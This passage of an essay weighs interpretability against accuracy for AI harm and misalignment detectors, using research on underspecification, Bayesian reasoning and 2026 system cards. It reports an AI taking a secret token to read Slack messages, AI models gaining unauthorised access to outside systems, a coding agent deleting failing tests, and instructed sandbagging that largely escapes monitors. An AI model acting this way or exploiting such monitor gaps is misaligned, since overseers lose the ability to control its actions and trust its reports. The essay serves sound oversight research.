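Any accurate model fitted to that data would tend to pick up the asthma pattern. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, but these models may behave very differently on other data. This is also the Rashomon effect, but here the choice of model affects performance in use.

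D'Amour's group trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test images, the 50 versions had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A version's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on distorted ones. The group also compared two classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their seed. Their calibration was nearly identical for the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different for a fifth type. In language models, the seed affected how far a model relied on gender stereotypes.

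These results support the claim that ordinary tests miss important faults, but they don't necessarily show that people should read a detector's parameters. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check for a specific behaviour the developer requires. One kind changes a single detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. A developer who suspects that a detector reacts to the names of weapons could run it on film reviews and history essays that contain them, without knowing anything about its parameters.

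But developers can design stress tests only for faults that someone has thought of. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each of 46 variables, plus ten terms for pairs of variables. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns that the original study had not recognised: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (AAAS), Caruana says he believes the neural network from the 1990s had learned such patterns, but nobody looked for them because they weren't in the readable rules. The readable model from 2015 had an AUROC of 0.858, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) or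 logistic regression (0.843).

Reading a model reveals a pattern, but the reader still has to recognise it as a fault. Caruana points out that the asthma pattern is neither right nor wrong in itself, because people should use it to forecast deaths under the usual care but not to decide who needs that care. The researchers noticed the pattern because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Reading also becomes impractical as models grow. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, but the model Caruana's group built with the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days had more than 4,000. The group discussed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

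Nobody could spot an odd weight among the thousands of unnamed ones in a linear probe. Named features make this easier, as the Anthropic researchers found with the feature for formatting instructions. Still, the conclusion of the argument for requiring interpretability is too strong. The rule that exposed the asthma problem came from a model that nobody planned to use, which suggests that developers can sometimes use a readable model to find the shortcuts in their data and then deploy a different model.

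### Misbehaviour that nobody has seen

When a detector raises no alert, the reassurance it offers depends on its recall. Suppose that developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model would deceive them strategically. They examine it with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest models, and it raises no alert. If *r* is the share of strategically deceptive models that the detector would flag, then

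$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{no alert}) = \frac{0.1(1-r)}{0.1(1-r)+0.9\times 0.99}$$

| Share of deceptive models the detector would flag | Chance that this model is deceptive |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 10% |

Developers can't measure this recall, because they lack reliably labelled examples of such models. Elsewhere, people fill such gaps with an understanding of how things work. Engineers can predict that a new bridge will bear a load that nobody has yet put on it, because they know how its materials respond to stress. The argument for detectors is similar:

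1. A test result is good evidence only about cases like those in the test.
2. For some kinds of misbehaviour, developers have no such cases.
3. If developers knew what a detector responds to, they could work out whether it would respond to misbehaviour of that kind.
4. Therefore, developers need to know what a detector responds to before they treat the absence of an alert as evidence of safety.

The third step is harder than the comparison with engineering suggests. The same laws of mechanics apply to every bridge, but there is no comparable theory of deception in language models. Even if developers had shown that a probe responds to conflicts between a model's output and what the model represents as true, they would still need to know that scheming always involves such a conflict.

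Even so, understanding a detector can show where it would fail. Developers who know that their probe responds to this kind of conflict can predict, without seeing an example, that it would miss a model that misleads people by selecting true statements. Knowing the parameters therefore gives better grounds for distrusting a detector than for trusting it, but this is very useful when deciding how much weight to give a detector that has flagged nothing.

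The conclusion also leaves out another possible source of evidence. If a detector trained on some kinds of lie worked equally well on many very different kinds, that would be a reason to expect it to work on a new kind, even if nobody understood how it worked. The lie detectors that Hopkins and colleagues tested did much worse on new kinds of lie, so they lack this evidence.

### Reasons that people can contest

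The arguments so far concern how well a detector works. Another concerns fairness to the people whose text a company blocks or whose accounts it closes:

1. People should be able to contest such decisions.
2. They can do so effectively only if they know the reasons.
3. A company can give the reasons only if it understands the detector that made the decision.
4. Therefore, companies should use only interpretable detectors for such decisions.

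European law adopts much of this argument but not its conclusion. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store content for their users and include social networks. If such a service removes or demotes someone's content or suspends their account because the content is illegal or against its terms, it must give them a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or term that the content breaks, an explanation of why it does so, and information on any use of automated means.

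Article 15 covers a wider group of online intermediaries but exempts most small companies. It requires yearly reports on content moderation, which must include indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error for any automated moderation. Neither article requires the company to understand a detector's parameters. It is less clear how these rules apply when a chatbot declines a request, since the chatbot is not obviously hosting anything.

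The law can require reasons without requiring interpretable parameters because "reasons" can mean two things. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, distinguish an explanation, which describes why someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. If a company removes a user's post for threatening a neighbour, the user mainly needs the justification. A human reviewer can provide it by citing the threatening sentence and the rule against threats, without knowing why a probe scored the post 0.93. The user can then object that the sentence was a quotation from a film.

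However, a justification is not always enough. Suppose a detector flags rude messages far more often if they are in a certain dialect. Each user who receives a notice may have been rude, so each justification is correct, but speakers of other dialects often break the same rule without punishment. The affected users can't contest this disparity because their notices don't mention it. Publishing separate error rates for different groups could reveal the problem without making the detector interpretable, but only if someone thought to compare dialects.

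When a company uses a guard model to generate its statements of reasons automatically, the stated reasons may not reflect how the model reached its decisions. The company can still make a stated reason matter by reversing the decision whenever the user refutes that reason. Fairness therefore seems to require a justification that the company will stand by, and only sometimes an account of the detector's parameters.

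### Reliability without understanding

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that a preference for understandable programs can harm patients. Hatherley and colleagues summarise his argument and then reply to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients care more about whether a treatment works than how it works. If an opaque program diagnoses more patients correctly than an understandable one, choosing the understandable one puts patients at risk. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no evidence of a benefit that makes up for this risk.

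This is close to reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. Applied to detectors, the argument is:

1. People can justifiably rely on a process that careful tests have shown to be reliable, even if nobody knows how it works.
2. Careful tests can show that a detector is reliable.
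3. Choosing a less reliable detector means missing more harm or blocking more harmless users.
4. Therefore, developers should choose the detector that does best in careful tests, whether or not anyone understands it.

The history of medicine also shows that a convincing explanation can do damage. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies, which remove the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer recurs. They changed their practice only after clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

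Hatherley's group replies that an accurate program doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors have to interpret its output and act on it. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm has a good record, particularly if they find it opaque. A less accurate program that doctors understand could therefore lead to better treatment. In a study the group cites, some doctors wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves, and one said the program didn't have to be very accurate.

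This reply may apply to people who review flagged conversations, since a flag on a long conversation is hard to check without some indication of what is wrong. It doesn't apply to a probe that passes cases to a guard model, because no person has to interpret the probe's score. Someone who agrees with London can accept the point and still judge detectors by their results, as long as developers test the detector and its reviewers together.

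A greater difficulty is that careful tests of detectors may not be possible. A drug trial measures whether patients recover, and its patients resemble those who will later take the drug, whereas a detector's test measures agreement with labels that may be wrong, often on invented cases. A detector that has proved reliable can also become less so. Many bacteria have become resistant to penicillin, which is on Hatherley's list of drugs that doctors used for decades before anyone understood them. People who want to get harmful requests past a detector adapt much faster. A company can deal with this by testing the detector repeatedly on new traffic, but only if it can tell which of the new cases are harmful.

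### The comparison with human judges

People are often opaque as well. Hatherley's group quotes Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that people are frequently mistaken about their real motives and can invent reasons afterwards. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at tasks such as diagnosis and prediction, and underestimate the value of statistical methods. This leads to an argument from consistency:

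1. We let human moderators make decisions although nobody can inspect their reasoning and the reasons they give may not be the real ones.
2. Detectors don't differ from human moderators in any way that justifies a stricter standard.
3. Therefore, we shouldn't require detectors to be interpretable.

The scale at which detectors operate might justify holding them to a stricter standard than human moderators. Suppose 100 moderators share a company's work equally, and one of them mistakes a dialect for aggression. About 1% of the messages in that dialect reach this moderator, and a colleague can correct the mistake on appeal. If the company's only detector makes the same mistake, it affects every message in that dialect, and an appeal to the same detector will fail.

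However, the detector's consistency also makes the mistake easier to find. A developer can run the detector on thousands of pairs of messages that differ only in dialect, whereas moderators would get tired and might guess the purpose of the test. The difference in scale is therefore a good reason to test detectors more strictly, but not by itself a reason to require interpretability.

People can also inspect a detector's weights and change the activations it reads, but they can't do anything comparable with a human moderator. We may accept opaque human judgement largely because we have no alternative. If so, we can't infer much from this about what to accept when we do have one. Hatherley and colleagues point out that such comparisons are a reason not to ban opaque systems altogether, but don't settle whether interpretable systems have advantages that justify preferring them.

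### What people do with explanations

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the common assumption that people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its estimate. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded estimate, so that only the presentation differed.

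In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at predicting its estimates. But they didn't follow its estimates significantly more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed that model's (p = 0.5, so chance could easily explain the difference). On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

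The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the weights, including this one, stayed closer to the bad estimate than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and typical US prices (p < 0.001). The results support this argument:

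1. One purpose of requiring interpretability is to help people follow a detector when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.
2. In experiments, showing people how a model works didn't achieve this and sometimes made it harder to spot mistakes.
3. Therefore, this purpose does not justify the requirement.

The researchers' later experiments suggest that the harm came from how they presented the information. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people who had seen them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared for participants who read a note saying that an apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. A company might therefore get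 better decisions by asking reviewers to judge a conversation before they see the detector's explanation.

In the draft paper *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz warn against drawing firm conclusions from such experiments. The participants are typically not experts, have no proper incentive to do well and have never used the model before, so the overload might disappear with practice. Bell and colleagues recruited people who worked in the relevant fields and still found no clear advantage for readable models, but their participants were also new to the models.

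Explanations of text classifiers often highlight the words that influenced the score. Fazelpour notes in *Disciplining deliberation* (2024) that some such explanations have made experts rely more on an AI system even when it was wrong. He adds that this is a fault of particular techniques and doesn't show that explanations have no value.

The experiments also do little to weaken the shortcut argument, because their participants judged one apartment after another, while Caruana's group studied a model's curves before any hospital used it. Researchers could test separately whether developers find more faults in readable detectors. They could hide the same faults in a readable and an unreadable detector, give the detectors to similar teams and count the faults each team finds.

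A readable rule is also easier to evade, at least for people who find out what it looks for.

### Whether the two criteria really conflict

Fazelpour argues that even if interpretable detectors make more errors, people don't necessarily have to choose between good decisions and the benefits they want from interpretability. Both sides often assume that they do. A trade-off between two formal measures shows a conflict between the values behind them only if the measures track those values, and often they don't. One health care algorithm used the cost of patients' treatment to represent their need for it, which underestimated the need of Black patients in particular. Predicting cost more accurately would not have meant predicting need more accurately. Measures of interpretability can fail in the same way. In one study that Fazelpour cites, people lost trust in a prediction when they saw that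 it came from a simple decision tree, although the simplicity was meant to increase their trust.

Fazelpour also shows that the most accurate model does not always lead to the most accurate decisions when people work with it. In his example, half of the cases are type 1 and half are type 2. The numbers measure error, so lower is better.

| Who decides | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
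| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Expert with model A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Expert with model B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Used alone, model A performs better than model B. But if each case goes to whichever partner is better at that type, the expert does better with model B, because the expert is strong where model B is weak. Anthropic's cascade benefited similarly because the probe and the guard model tended to make different mistakes.

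The example shows that developers should measure the errors of the whole system, but it does little to support interpretability, because nothing in it makes model B easier to understand. To divide the work, a developer needs to know where each partner is weak, and can learn this from separate error rates. Fazelpour makes a stronger point about updates, which can make a model more accurate overall but worse in cases where its users had good reason to rely on it. People who understand the model may be better prepared for that.

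Grote and Buchholz agree that the conflict is often only apparent, and argue that resolving it is mainly a matter of knowledge rather than ethics. They say a real trade-off exists only if accuracy and interpretability can't both be achieved and the choice between them is hard because neither option is better in every relevant way. Once people specify the task clearly, at least one of these conditions often fails. Sometimes both goals are achievable, as with Rudin's three-rule model, which uses only age and the number of past crimes but predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS, a complex commercial system used in US courts. In other cases, one goal clearly matters more. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is opaque, but scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them in experiments, so for now they have good reason to prefer accuracy.

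A probe at the start of a cascade resembles AlphaFold because a guard model checks the cases it passes on, so developers can reasonably choose the probe for its accuracy and cost. Choosing this way works less well for a detector that suspends accounts. However much developers know about the detector, they still have to decide how many wrongly suspended users they would accept to stop one attacker, which is a moral question. They also have to choose the purpose that makes stopping attackers more important than avoiding wrongful suspensions, or the reverse. Knowledge can show that some supposed moral dilemmas are not real, but it doesn't remove all of them.

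### Why harm and misalignment classifiers differ

For most harm classifiers, the reliability argument is the strongest. Experts can label new requests, paid attackers can look for weaknesses, and successful appeals reveal false alarms. Developers can therefore get good evidence that a detector works without understanding its parameters, though inspecting it can help them think of better tests. Users whose accounts a company closes need reasons, which can usually come from the written policy and the text. New kinds of attack are a problem, but once someone has found one, the company can collect examples and test against them. The main exception is harm so severe that a single miss could be a catastrophe, such as help with a biological weapon, because the company needs to find weaknesses before the first real failure.

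The second premise of the reliability argument fails for strategic deception, because nobody can yet carry out the careful tests. Researchers can test a detector on models they instructed or trained to deceive, but its accuracy on those models may not carry over to deception that arises without such instruction or training. The comparison with human judges is also weaker, since no group of people has a proven record of recognising a language model's hidden intentions. The argument from unseen cases applies fully, and so does the shortcut argument, because artificial examples are likely to share accidental features that real deception would lack.

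Developers most need interpretability when they lack labelled cases of deception, but that is also when it is hardest to establish, because they need those cases to check that a direction in the model's activations represents deception. If they mislabel a direction, the false reassurance could do more damage than a bad explanation in content moderation, where a stream of appeals can reveal the error.

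The case for requiring interpretability depends on the available evidence, so it isn't always stronger for misalignment detectors than for harm classifiers. If a coding agent deletes a test that its code keeps failing, reviewers can see what it did, and developers can collect many such cases. They can then judge a detector of that behaviour largely by its results, as they can a harm classifier.

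## Ways of applying both criteria to one detector

After a developer has measured the errors of several detectors and tested what their parameters mean, the detector that performs best may not be the most interpretable. One rule is to ignore interpretability and choose the detector whose errors do the least harm. Another is to set a minimum for performance and choose the most interpretable detector that reaches it. A third is to make the requirement depend on what the developer does when the detector flags something.

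An invented case shows how the rules differ. Suppose 100 of every million exchanges with a chatbot are harmful, and a miss does 1,000 units of harm while a false alarm does 1. Detector A is a probe on raw activations that nobody can interpret. Detector B is a short weighted sum of named features, and the names have passed tests on hard negatives. The last row shows how A would perform in real traffic if it relied on a shortcut that worked only in the test data.

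| Detector | Harmful exchanges caught | Missed | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, opaque | 92 | 8 | 500 | 8,500 |
| B, readable | 88 | 12 | 600 | 12,600 |
| A in use, with a hidden shortcut | 60 | 40 | 500 | 40,500 |

### Performance alone

On the test results, A is better by 4,100 per million exchanges. Anyone who accepts the two prices can check this without agreeing on what "interpretable" means. But the difference could be due to chance. If the developer had tested each detector on a separate set of 100 harmful cases, the 95% interval for the difference in recall would run from about −4 to 12 percentage points. Each detector would need more than 400 harmful cases for the interval to exclude zero.

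More test cases of the same kind would not reveal the shortcut. If *p* is the chance that A relies on one, then

$$\text{expected cost of A} = 8{,}500(1-p) + 40{,}500p = 8{,}500 + 32{,}000p$$

Suppose inspection would have removed the same shortcut from B, so B's cost stays at 12,600. B is then better if *p* is above 4,100/32,000, or about 13%. This calculation counts only errors and gives understanding no value of its own, so even someone who cares only about performance has a reason to prefer B when a shortcut is likely enough.

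The assumption about inspection is generous to B. Suppose instead that the shortcut is in the data from which both detectors learned, and that inspection finds it in B with probability *q*. If inspection fails, B also catches only 60 harmful exchanges and costs 40,600. The break-even point becomes

$$p = \frac{4{,}100}{4{,}000 + 28{,}000q}$$

| Chance that inspection finds the shortcut | B is better if the chance of a shortcut is above |
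|---|---|
| 100% | 13% |
| 75% | 16% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 0% | never |

A readable detector is therefore worth much less to a team that seldom spots faults. The experiment with hidden faults suggested earlier would give an estimate of *q*.

The weight given to a miss is hard to estimate, but it has little effect on the break-even point here. With perfect inspection, any weight from 100 to 10,000 puts that point between about 12.5% and 16%. Misses account for most of the difference between A and B and all of the damage from the shortcut, so a higher weight increases both by almost the same proportion.

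### Estimating the chance of a shortcut

A company's past detectors are one source of evidence. If three of 20 similar detectors had lost much of their recall in use, the estimated chance of such a loss would be 15%, but the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 38%, which is too wide to settle the choice between A and B.

A few harmful cases from real use can be much more informative. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a shortcut, and then obtains ten such cases. A should catch each one with probability 0.92 if it has no shortcut and 0.60 if it has one. If it catches nine, the chance of a shortcut falls to 2.6% by Bayes' rule, and A is the better choice. If it catches eight, the chance is still 17%, which favours B when inspection is reliable. If it catches six, the chance rises to 92%.

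The developer has to find these ten cases without using A, because any case found through A is one that A has already caught. Finding them by reading exchanges at random would mean reading about 100,000. Complaints and police inquiries are quicker sources, though the cases they bring in may be unusual. For strategic deception, there are not ten confirmed cases, so *p* remains largely a matter of judgement.

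As in the pneumonia study, a shortcut found in the readable detector is evidence that the opaque one, trained on the same data, may have learned it too. Correcting that data and retraining A may then be better than using either detector unchanged.

### A performance minimum

Under the second rule, the choice depends on the minimum. If a detector must catch at least 85 of the 100 harmful exchanges with at most 1,000 false alarms, both detectors pass and the developer chooses B. If it must catch 90, only A passes. How far a detector exceeds the minimum makes no difference. With a minimum of 85, the developer would choose B even over an opaque detector that caught 99.

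One remedy is to limit how much more a readable detector may cost than the best detector. In the case with perfect inspection, that limit should be 32,000*p*, the expected damage from the shortcut. B's extra cost is over the limit when the chance of a shortcut is 5% (a limit of 1,600) but within it when the chance is 20% (a limit of 6,400). The rule gives the same answer as calculating expected cost, but a company can set the limit before it sees any results, which makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit a detector it already prefers.

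The rule works best when several detectors are too close in accuracy for the test to separate, because choosing the most interpretable one then loses no measurable accuracy. The minimum should apply separately to each important kind of input, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

### Screening traffic

The third rule is to consider what happens after a flag and how anyone would discover that the flag was wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published documents that give some of the information needed to apply this rule.

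A false alarm does little harm when a detector only selects exchanges for a closer check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's two-stage system for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. Some of the fast first-stage classifiers read activations. In the second stage, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard classifies the responses it receives using a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. In higher-risk uses, activation patterns can also trigger a pause in the text being sent to the user while a separate check runs. A false alarm at that stage causes a short wait, so performance and speed are the right criteria, and detector A would be a reasonable choice unless it was likely to rely on a shortcut.

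OpenAI tested the two stages together on borderline cases from real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic conversations. Results on these deliberately hard cases help compare versions of the system, but they don't measure its precision on ordinary traffic. The description of the system also leaves out what the activation patterns represent.

gpt-oss-safeguard gives developers written reasons for its decisions, which may not reflect how it reached them, but no evidence from its activations. Each developer supplies the policy, so the model has no single error rate, and a developer who rewrites a clause has to measure the errors again.

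Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company accepted a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity while it worked to lower its classifiers' false positive rate. The passage gives no figure for the rate or the margin, and doesn't describe the classifiers' inputs or what a blocked user learns about the reason. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. A harmless user whose task goes there can still get an answer, so a false alarm of this kind does less harm than a refusal.

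OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announces a misalignment monitor for all external use of Astra that involves tools, but gives no error rates and no evidence from activations. The system card adds that the monitor reads the model's chain of thought, its actions and the rest of the conversation, and can pause or end a conversation if it finds a serious problem. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss misaligned behaviour or react after the harm is done, but the card's description of the monitor gives no error rates for live traffic.

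In some products, the user can read the monitor's explanation, look at what the agent did and decide whether to let the agent resume. The explanation is useful even if it doesn't faithfully describe the monitor's computation. For example, a user who reads that the agent deleted a folder without permission knows whether they gave permission. Privacy commitments sometimes prevent the monitor from giving a detailed explanation.

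### Sanctions against users

Suspending accounts based only on flags from either hypothetical detector would be a mistake. Only 92 of A's 592 flags (16%) and 88 of B's 688 (13%) are correct. If each flag concerned a different user, more than four in five suspended users would have done nothing wrong, and making A readable would not lower that share.

A company therefore needs a person or a much more precise second detector to confirm each violation. B's named features might help a reviewer find the relevant part of a long conversation, and this would be worth measuring.

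OpenAI's procedure broadly follows this pattern. Accounts that reach a risk threshold may get deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. The company can then monitor an account more closely, apply stricter blocking or restrict access, and it suspends or bans accounts when it is more concerned. OpenAI calls such measures "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive security work. Its description of the procedure doesn't include an error rate for these decisions. The share of suspensions that the company reverses on appeal would be useful, although it would miss the many wrongly suspended users who never appeal.

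### Claims that a model is misaligned

A detector's errors can also distort a comparison between models. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the last turn in a simulated workspace. A monitor then rated the results for misalignment from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

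Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be due to chance. But the comparison is valid only if the monitor works equally well on both models. If both had misbehaved equally often and there were no false alarms, these counts would mean that the monitor's recall on Astra was 47% of its recall on Sol. Lower recall on Astra is a real concern, because OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought and reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. However, taking a token is visible in the record of actions, and in OpenAI's other tests, monitors given only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. A drop in recall this large therefore seems unlikely for conspicuous misbehaviour.

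False alarms would have the opposite effect. If the monitor had the same false positive rate as detector A, 0.05%, about 27 of each model's flags would be false, leaving 7 correct flags for Astra and 46 for Sol. That is a much larger relative difference than the published one. Without the monitor's error rates on these tasks, one can't work out from the 53% fall in flags how much misbehaviour changed. OpenAI treats the result mainly as an additional signal about risk inside the company.

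Neither model received a level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. This is more reassuring for some kinds of plan than for others. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a target planted in a cybersecurity test, a monitor with access to the full record caught every successful attack.

Deliberate underperformance was much harder to catch. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of the production monitor flagged almost none of the questions that the model had answered correctly before and now got wrong. Some of these were probably ordinary mistakes, but that can't explain a recall near zero. On programming tasks, the same layer caught fewer than half of the cases, and only 2.1% when OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI concludes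 that it probably couldn't catch covert underperformance reliably. When this layer raises no alert, a developer therefore learns almost nothing about whether the model is hiding its abilities.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. To look for others that it might have overlooked, the company used detectors to scan about 481 million transcripts. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents but no others as severe.

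This scan combines a readable first stage with an opaque second one. Anyone can understand what the first stage searches for and see that the scan covers only misconduct involving the internet. The evidence about recall is weaker. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time if they were unrelated. The chance is probably higher here because all four came from tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because its search for transcripts with internet access was incomplete. Testing how well Claude judges a transcript would not have revealed that gap.

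A broader claim about a model needs other evidence as well. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the models in question and an alignment assessment. An appendix covers monitoring, including evaluations of the automated monitor. A conclusion based on several kinds of evidence can still hold if one detector fails, provided the other evidence wouldn't miss the same problem.

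### Training signals

Developers can also use a detector's score to train a model, but training changes the exchanges that the detector sees. Suppose a developer penalises the chatbot for every exchange that A flags, until A no longer flags any harmful ones. A's results would be the same whether about eight harmful exchanges per million remained, of the kind that A always missed, or there were still 100 because the chatbot had moved towards kinds of harm that A doesn't recognise.

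A second detector can distinguish these outcomes if the developer has kept it out of training. If B's misses are unrelated to A's, B would flag about 7 of the 8 harmful exchanges in the first case and 88 of the 100 in the second. Its 600 false alarms would bring the totals to about 607 and 688 flags. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 25 by chance, so a million exchanges would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. But training may also have changed the false alarm rate, so someone should read a sample of the flags.

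When a detector's score is used to train a chatbot, an independent check matters more than interpretability. Understanding the detector can still help a developer decide whether to train on it at all. A developer who knows that a detector responds mainly to hostile wording can predict that training on its score would make the chatbot more polite but not necessarily safer.

Likewise, if developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, its chain of thought would become weaker evidence of what the model was doing. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's chain of thought. Even so, Astra became better able to control what it wrote there during training, and OpenAI is still investigating why. The company is also looking for training methods that make a model easier to monitor without rewarding concealment. Until such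 methods exist, a developer who trains on a detector's score makes that score weaker evidence about the trained model.
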